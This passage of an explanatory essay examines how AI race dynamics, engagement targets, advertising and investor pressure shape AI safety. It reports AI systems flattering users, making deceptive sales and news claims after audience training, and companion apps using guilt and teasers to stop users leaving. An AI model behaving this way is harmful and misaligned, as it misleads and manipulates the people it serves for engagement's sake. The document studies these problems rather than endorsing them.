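| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, which is far more drastic than adding a few weeks of testing. If the labs could delay by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

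If one lab alone cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances the whole industry, so the labs voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set. Actual releases, however, come late and leave things out, and they also reach foreign competitors.

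Gan calls these numbers illustrative. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. He assumed the discount rate, the prize's share and the division of computing power. He also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter if labs raced this hard, but not that the prize makes real labs do so.

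The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average. If that risk is below about 12%, the labs don't choose the assumed 50%, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%, although the researchers weren't asked to assume a rapid takeoff.

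Gan's model also leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the takeoff. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, which gives it a reason to keep computing power for its customers, but also a reason to race for better models that those customers will pay for. Leaving out this income could therefore bias the result in either direction.

### When rivals can react

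The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, anywhere from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, but if it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

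Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only the leader slows, it gives up (1 − g)α, which is more, because its rival keeps gaining on it. The outcome depends on where λ, a summary measure of the disaster rate when firms race, falls between these amounts:

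- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slow pace together, because each would do better by racing.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both racing and slowing together are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate of 0.9 falls in the middle range. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448. Slowing alone reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race. If it expected the rival to slow down too, it would prefer to slow, and both firms would be better off.

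In the middle range, the same two firms with the same technology can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. They can therefore avoid a race without a change of character or ownership, but someone has to change what the firms expect of each other.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases a product, it can speed up unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, holding back therefore becomes unstable if the delay before a rival finds out is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator", an outside tester who follows a company's internal research, could shorten the delay. Their result differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. A team that chooses only once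 is tempted to cut safety when it learns the race is close, but firms that choose repeatedly can also use that information to punish a rival that speeds up.

Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which a firm that stops can never restart and isn't sure its rival is rational. If the firm trusts its rival only moderately, faster detection can reduce the disadvantage of waiting to stop second. Each firm may then wait for the other to stop first, although fast enough detection makes stopping stable again. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs.

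*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because its players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement depends largely on whether a firm can reduce the danger by holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leader's progress creates danger, so a leader that stops reduces the danger at least until its rival catches up. A firm that expects someone else to cause the catastrophe anyway gains nothing by holding back, however large the catastrophe would be.

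In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar trap when there are too many firms. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and as the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

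Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the number of firms, and reverses at the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make a small field safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside their development. If so, cutting off computing power does not always make AI safer.

In these models, a firm can race without being greedy or reckless, but the models differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve matters, and according to the school's account, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. With four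 labs, it must be worth more than eight times that value. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

Developers racing to release a model first can save time by testing it less. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for testing risks losing market share. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

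Both accounts could be true. An automated test that runs overnight may replace weeks of manual work, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that the testing is worse. But automated tests are better at checking for known dangers than at finding new ones, and people need time to probe a model for unexpected behaviour. Outsiders would have to compare what the old and new tests caught to know how much was lost.

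Some developers' safety frameworks, the published rules that set the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities, also take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's framework at the time contained a similar provision.

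Fudenberg and Koh show how such a clause could help, even though it looks like a loophole. In one of their equilibria, each firm holds back as long as the other does, because any breach would lead both to race forever. The clause could similarly deter OpenAI's rivals from carelessness if they feared that OpenAI would respond by relaxing its own safeguards.

I doubt that it works this way in practice.

 

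A rival that has already decided to cut corners to win probably cares little whether OpenAI relaxes its safeguards too. Developers also can't easily observe each other's safeguards, so two that wrongly suspect each other of weakening them could both relax their rules.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

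Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models. Amodei had described the underlying problem a month earlier at the World Economic Forum. Fudenberg and Koh quote him as saying that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too, but that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

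The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close, because pausing is expensive then, and the new condition removes the promise in that situation. It also lets Anthropic judge the size of its own lead when a large estimate would cost it money. If rivals had been counting on Anthropic to stop, the change gave them one less reason to hold back.

Gan's results lend some support to both sides. One lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, but it still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so it isn't pointless. The labs in his model are all equally careful, so it can't test Anthropic's claim that the world is safer with a careful company in front. Dropping the pledge didn't rule out pauses, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training later that year.

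The revision is fairly good evidence for the claim about competition. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, yet their company still gave up its most demanding promise, with a condition that refers to rivals. The revision is weaker evidence against the claims about greed and investors, because a company that wanted to please its shareholders could have made the same change and given the same reason.

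### Whether a careful leader pulls rivals upward

Anthropic has long argued that it can start a "race to the top" by adopting safety practices that its rivals then feel they must match. Safety frameworks are the natural test of this claim. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required the companies to publish them, and the order is consistent with the other two imitating Anthropic.

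But governments were also pressing developers to publish safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers for theirs. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris the following February. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI produced theirs around that deadline. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. California also passed a law that year requiring large developers to have a framework.

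The first few safety frameworks look partly like imitation, while most later ones appeared when all the companies were under pressure. These explanations overlap, because officials could more easily ask every company for a framework once a few had shown what one looked like. A careful leader may raise its rivals' safety standards mainly by giving governments an example to copy.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when it requires a long delay. Rivals copied Anthropic's document, which shows that they wanted to look as responsible as Anthropic, but not that they would have matched a costly pause. Anthropic withdrew its own pledge before that could be tested.

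A more demanding case came in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing capability growth so that safety research could catch up. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Optimists predict this kind of imitation, and Fudenberg and Koh think embedded evaluators would make restraint easier to sustain. But Altman's commitment was still only a pledge, and accepting evaluators demands much less of a company than slowing down.

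### Insiders ask for a common rule

In July 2026, before their bosses raised the issue, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a call for the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of frontier development.

The signatories' choice of addressee suggests they believed that no single employer could safely slow down alone. They asked for something that would work across companies and countries. If they had thought their own managers were the problem, they would have had more reason to petition them. The signatories also know more than outsiders about how release decisions are made, and many had reason to worry about annoying their employers.

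The statement doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues disagreed or didn't care. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown that might cost them money. People inside an industry can favour rules for selfish reasons. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That motive is self-interested too, but it would not make the rules a bad idea.

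In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. Suppose they pushed every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. In Gan's model, the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves less computing power for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%.

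## How sales and engagement targets change what AI systems say

Pressure to grow can change what a developer's model says, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter or deceive users. The company measures something such as users' approval, the time they spend or the sales they bring in, and uses the results to train the model or decide which version to release. If flattery improves those results, the model becomes more flattering.

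Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Competition may be even worse at correcting sycophancy than at correcting hidden defects, because users who enjoy flattery reward the developers who supply it.

### From a target to an answer

Developers shape a model's answers partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's scoring criteria, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

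Which answer training favours depends on how much weight it gives to quality and to user approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If approval makes up a fraction t of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8(1 − t) + 0.5t and the flattering one 0.6(1 − t) + 0.8t. The flattering answer scores higher when t exceeds 40%. A developer that raises t from 35% to 45% therefore reverses which answer training favours, though it may think the adjustment is small.

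User data can also shape a model without being used to train it. Developers often run A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. A company that tries ten versions and keeps the one that brings the most users back is selecting for whatever brings them back, whether that is better answers or more praise.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

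On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training score. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. It said the clicks probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't say how much weight the clicks carried, so outsiders can't work out how much of the shift they caused.

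Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who tried it by hand worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks didn't test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. So the company had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It relied on the metrics, and later said this was the wrong decision.

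By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases based on its testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

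Journalists describe the same decision less favorably. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the Times, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

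In both accounts, the enthusiasm the company measured outweighed experts' doubts, but the accounts differ on how much warning the company had. If testers could say only that something felt off, releasing the update looks like an honest mistake. The company took a greater risk with its users if the tone team had specifically warned that the model was too eager to validate people.

The problem also began before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Times investigation, that Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March. The senders described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. These users had been talking to an earlier version, so going back to the previous one couldn't solve the whole problem.

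The Decoder reports that the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT‑4o update. Some people in a group that large would have had a crisis anyway, so the count doesn't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened one. Lawsuits against OpenAI claim that it did in particular cases, but these are allegations rather than court findings.

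The quick withdrawal fits the earlier point that competition corrects faults customers can see. Such extravagant praise was easy to notice and mock. It is harder to notice when a model sides with its users somewhat too often, especially for those users themselves.

### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI's update changed several things at once. El and Zou (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Moloch's Bargain*, training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

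For every product, a model wrote two pitches. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model only on the winning pitch. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also had to predict the customers' comments, so it could learn what they had liked.

They then tested each trained model against its untrained original and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material. The table gives the results for text feedback.

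| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

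Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist campaign rhetoric and more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

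The absolute changes are mostly small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or only about three more in every thousand pitches. The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method. That method increased misleading pitches by only 5.7%.

It is also unclear how much of the deception the audience caused. Qwen made more misleading claims about products while barely selling any better, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Perhaps the training made the models less careful about facts in general. El and Zou could test this by training a third set of models on pitches picked at random. If those models became just as misleading, the customers' choices would not be the cause.

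Real people shared some of the simulated customers' tastes. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the original Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they judged only how appealing the pitches were, so the result doesn't show that false claims caused the preference.

Even a small increase in the share of false pitches can matter when a model writes millions of advertisements. A seller who sees sales rise after such training has no reason to look for the three extra false pitches in a thousand, and most people who read them won't find out they're false.

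### Whether people prefer flattery

Users might dislike flattery once they recognise it, and competition would then drive it out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 AI models and 2,405 people.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with these posters 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o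 and members of the Llama 3 family, so the exact figures may not hold for models on sale in late 2026.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of messages. Half of them, chosen at random, got a model that validated them, and the rest got one that disapproved. Compared with the others, people who got validation rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

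Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher for quality. Those who chatted with the validating model trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described such models as "objective" or "honest". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

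A developer that trains on ratings like these, or releases whichever version people say they will return to, will tend to select the sycophantic model. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't using the chatbot and can't rate its answers.

These results have some limitations. The experiments compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so people may have disliked being criticised more than they enjoyed being flattered. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral answers as agreement. All participants were in the United States, and they reported their intentions after a single session, which is weaker evidence than their later behaviour. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, so validation may have been the right answer for some people.

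### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. These farewells let a company see when it is about to lose a user's attention.

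De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply as manipulative if it used any of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a mental-wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

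Flourish shows that an app can be a companion without pressuring its users to stay. It was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons, but one app is too few to show that its business model or legal form made the difference. Among the other five, Chai, which carried advertising, manipulated users least. Replika carried no advertising and manipulated them more than twice as often. The researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained their models. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover may beg someone to stay without any instruction from the company.

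The tactics keep users chatting longer, whatever the companies intended. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After a polite farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

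The researchers attributed the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no effect of enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would record these people as more engaged, even though they were trying to leave.

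Users could punish a manipulative app by leaving it for good. To test whether they would, De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm in a role-play message, and 70 when it pleaded that it needed the user. When the companion hinted that there was one more thing to say, the average was 43, no higher than after the neutral farewell, even though participants recognised the hint as more manipulative.

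So the tactic that held people longest also lost the company no goodwill. In terms of Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, users would punish a company for begging or threatening by taking their future business away, but they would not do so for a well-judged teaser. However, these participants were reading about a fictional app, and people who meet the same trick every evening may tire of it.

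Companies can also find it hard to remove a feature once users are attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Character.ai and Chai have since been involved in legal disputes, which may give companies that make AI companions another reason to be careful.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

A flat subscription gives a company reason to keep customers, but little reason to make them write more. Suppose each message costs a cent in computing power. An extra message from a subscriber then loses the company a cent. If the company can show an advertisement worth three cents beside the message, it earns two cents instead, so it profits from heavy use.

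OpenAI once called advertising a "last resort", as Storyboard18 recalls. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI issued a "code red" order on 2 December 2025 to focus its resources on improving ChatGPT and postpone advertising, shopping agents and other projects. OpenAI thus put the product ahead of early revenue, but a month and a half later, in January 2026, it announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. Altman cited the enormous cost of running the service and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay.

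OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will always label ads and keep them separate from the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that the test covers the free version and the cheap Go subscription. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day, and anyone can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan.

These promises mainly address the fear that an advertiser will buy a favourable answer. OpenAI could keep them and its model could still learn to prolong conversations. Ending every reply with a tempting question, as Jessie did with her "one more thing", would mention no product but would create more chances to show ads. OpenAI also says it puts long-term value to users ahead of short-term revenue, which would rule this out if the company kept to it, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did.

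In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that few people dismissed the ads, and that it would extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI had a financial interest in reporting good news. Trust is also a poor way to detect this kind of problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more.

The expansion makes an independent test possible. Researchers could send the same questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after ads arrive in a country, and compare how long the answers are, how many follow-up questions they include and which products they mention. If the answers changed only where ads appeared, advertising would be the likely cause.

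### Telling usefulness from flattery

Return rates are not a bad measure in themselves. People come back to a good dentist, and someone whose assistant found a mistake in a contract will probably use it again.

The version of an assistant a company chooses can depend on how long it waits before measuring retention. Suppose a frank assistant keeps 80% of its users each month. A flattering one keeps 85% in the first month but only 70% in each later month, as people discover that its praise is worth little. For every hundred users who started with each, the flattering assistant has 85 left after one month and the frank one has 80. After three months, the flattering assistant has 42 and the frank one has 51. A company that tested for only one month would pick the wrong version even if it cared only about retention. After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

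A longer test helps only if users eventually find out that the chatbot was wrong. If it agrees with someone who wrongly thinks a quarrel was all their sister's fault, that person may never learn otherwise, and may remember the chatbot as the only one who understood.

Companies do sometimes accept lower scores. OpenAI withdrew a version that its test users had liked. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, varunprajan quotes Kashmir Hill, one of the Times reporters, who wrote that OpenAI had since made the chatbot safer and that this meant "less usage". She doesn't say there how much usage fell. OpenAI acted after public embarrassment and as lawsuits accumulated, so it may have acted more because the harm had become expensive than because it was willing to sacrifice growth.

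Researchers could distinguish usefulness from flattery by having both parties to a quarrel describe it to the same assistant. If the assistant tells each of them they were right, it is flattering at least one. A developer could also give some users correct answers that contradict them and others wrong answers that please them, on questions where a mistake does no harm. If the users who were correctly contradicted came back more often, a retention target would favor usefulness over flattery.

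Some weeks after its AI gives someone personal advice, a company could ask whether they made up with their friend or regret what they did. A companion app's engagement figures could exclude any time spent after the user says goodbye. Because OpenAI has promised to act on its testers' doubts, outsiders can also ask how many updates it has held back even though A/B tests showed that users liked them.

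## What investors can make an AI company do

A developer that holds back a popular update gives up some growth, and its investors may object. Investors seldom decide how a company tests a model or when it releases one, so their objections matter only if they can take away something the executives need.

Investors' most obvious power is voting. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so investors with a majority of the votes can replace an executive who keeps delaying releases. Some investors also negotiate a board seat, which lets them see internal forecasts and argue about budgets long before an issue reaches a shareholder vote.

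A company that needs more money has to please investors even if they have no votes. Suppose it is worth $100 billion and raises $10 billion by issuing new shares. The new investors get 10 ÷ 110, or about 9% of the company. If a safety delay has halved its value to $50 billion, the same $10 billion buys them 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. That leaves the founders and staff with a smaller share, so they have a reason to avoid bad news before a funding round.

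Some investors also supply a developer's computing power. They can offer scarce chips to a rival or refuse to expand a contract, which may hurt the developer sooner than a lost vote would. Employees who own shares lose money if caution lowers the share price, and they can pressure the company by threatening to leave for a competitor.

In the safeguard rule, these levers raise C, the safeguard's cost to the firm. The extra testing in the earlier example costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Suppose it also creates a 5% chance that investors pull out of a funding round, which would cost the company $2 billion. That adds an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, bringing the total to $120 million. This exceeds the harm prevented, so the company would skip the testing even if it had to pay for all the harm itself.

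Investors could use the same powers to demand caution. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company gains little when one developer takes customers from another, and it loses money if an accident damages the rest of the economy. But the fund would have to recognise the danger and have votes or some other way to press the developer.

### Whether only profit maximisers stay at the frontier

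One pessimistic argument holds that investors hardly need to use these levers, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier in the first place. It runs as follows:

1. A company must train models close to the best available if it wants to understand the technology's dangers and attract good researchers.
2. This takes so much computing power that only profit-seeking technology companies and very large investors can pay for it.
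3. These backers support only companies that seem to be maximising profit, since they could put their money into a less cautious developer instead.
4. A company that puts safety ahead of profit therefore loses its computing power and falls behind. Unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety rules last only while they cost little.

People who argue this way accept that profit and safety often coincide, because reliable models sell. They worry about the cases where the two conflict, and they want the public to focus less on companies' charters and more on legislation.

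Anthropic's leaders agree that a company has to stay near the frontier, and gave this as a reason for dropping their pledge to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But people can understand some of the dangers without building the most advanced model. University researchers measured flattery and manipulative farewells by talking to products that anyone could use.

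Anthropic's huge computing commitments strongly support the claim about money, but the company also earns money from customers and has large reserves. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion still on hand of the $141 billion it had raised by October. Its share sales in November brought in roughly another $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The cash on hand and the November proceeds together are more than three times the computing commitments due within 12 months, so Anthropic could get through a bad year without asking investors for more, though it couldn't meet all its commitments that way.

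The weakest part of the argument is the claim that backers insist on maximum profit. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that it might act against their financial interests, and that they could not outvote its founders. Investors still sought nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Rai's *Anthropic IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said that the company's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to discount the stock. Strong demand doesn't rule that out, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the duty. Some buyers may also have doubted that Anthropic would sacrifice much profit.

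A legal version of the same claim is probably exaggerated. In this version, a listed company such as Microsoft might breach its duty to its own shareholders by financing a developer that could refuse to release a model. But American courts rarely overrule an investment by informed directors who have no personal interest in it, and a technology company can have good business reasons for backing a cautious developer.

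Events in 2026 also contradict the strong form of the conclusion. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in September amid security concerns. Investors still backed its next funding round, though with less money than the company had hoped for. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that year and remained at the frontier.

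But those pauses lasted only weeks. Investors who tolerate a delay that short might still abandon a developer that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on. This weaker version of the argument is plausible but untested.

### OpenAI's board and its backers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the non-profit's board in charge. The board's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Altman had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could develop powerful AI without commercial pressure.

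The board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board and no vote on the decision. But it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them held shares in the company, which was then worth over $80 billion. Venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return.

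*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman was back at OpenAI four days after the board removed him, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but standing by its decision would have left it running a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft brought this about without votes or a board seat, because it had enough computing power and money to offer the whole workforce somewhere else to work.

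The evidence is mixed for the common account of the episode as a victory of money over safety. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board explained so little. The crisis shows that a board can lose a dispute even when it has the legal authority to decide it, and there is little reason to think this board would have won a dispute about a dangerous model.

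Investors then used their funding to press OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into the company, reportedly on terms that let them turn the money into debt if it did not become a for-profit business within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

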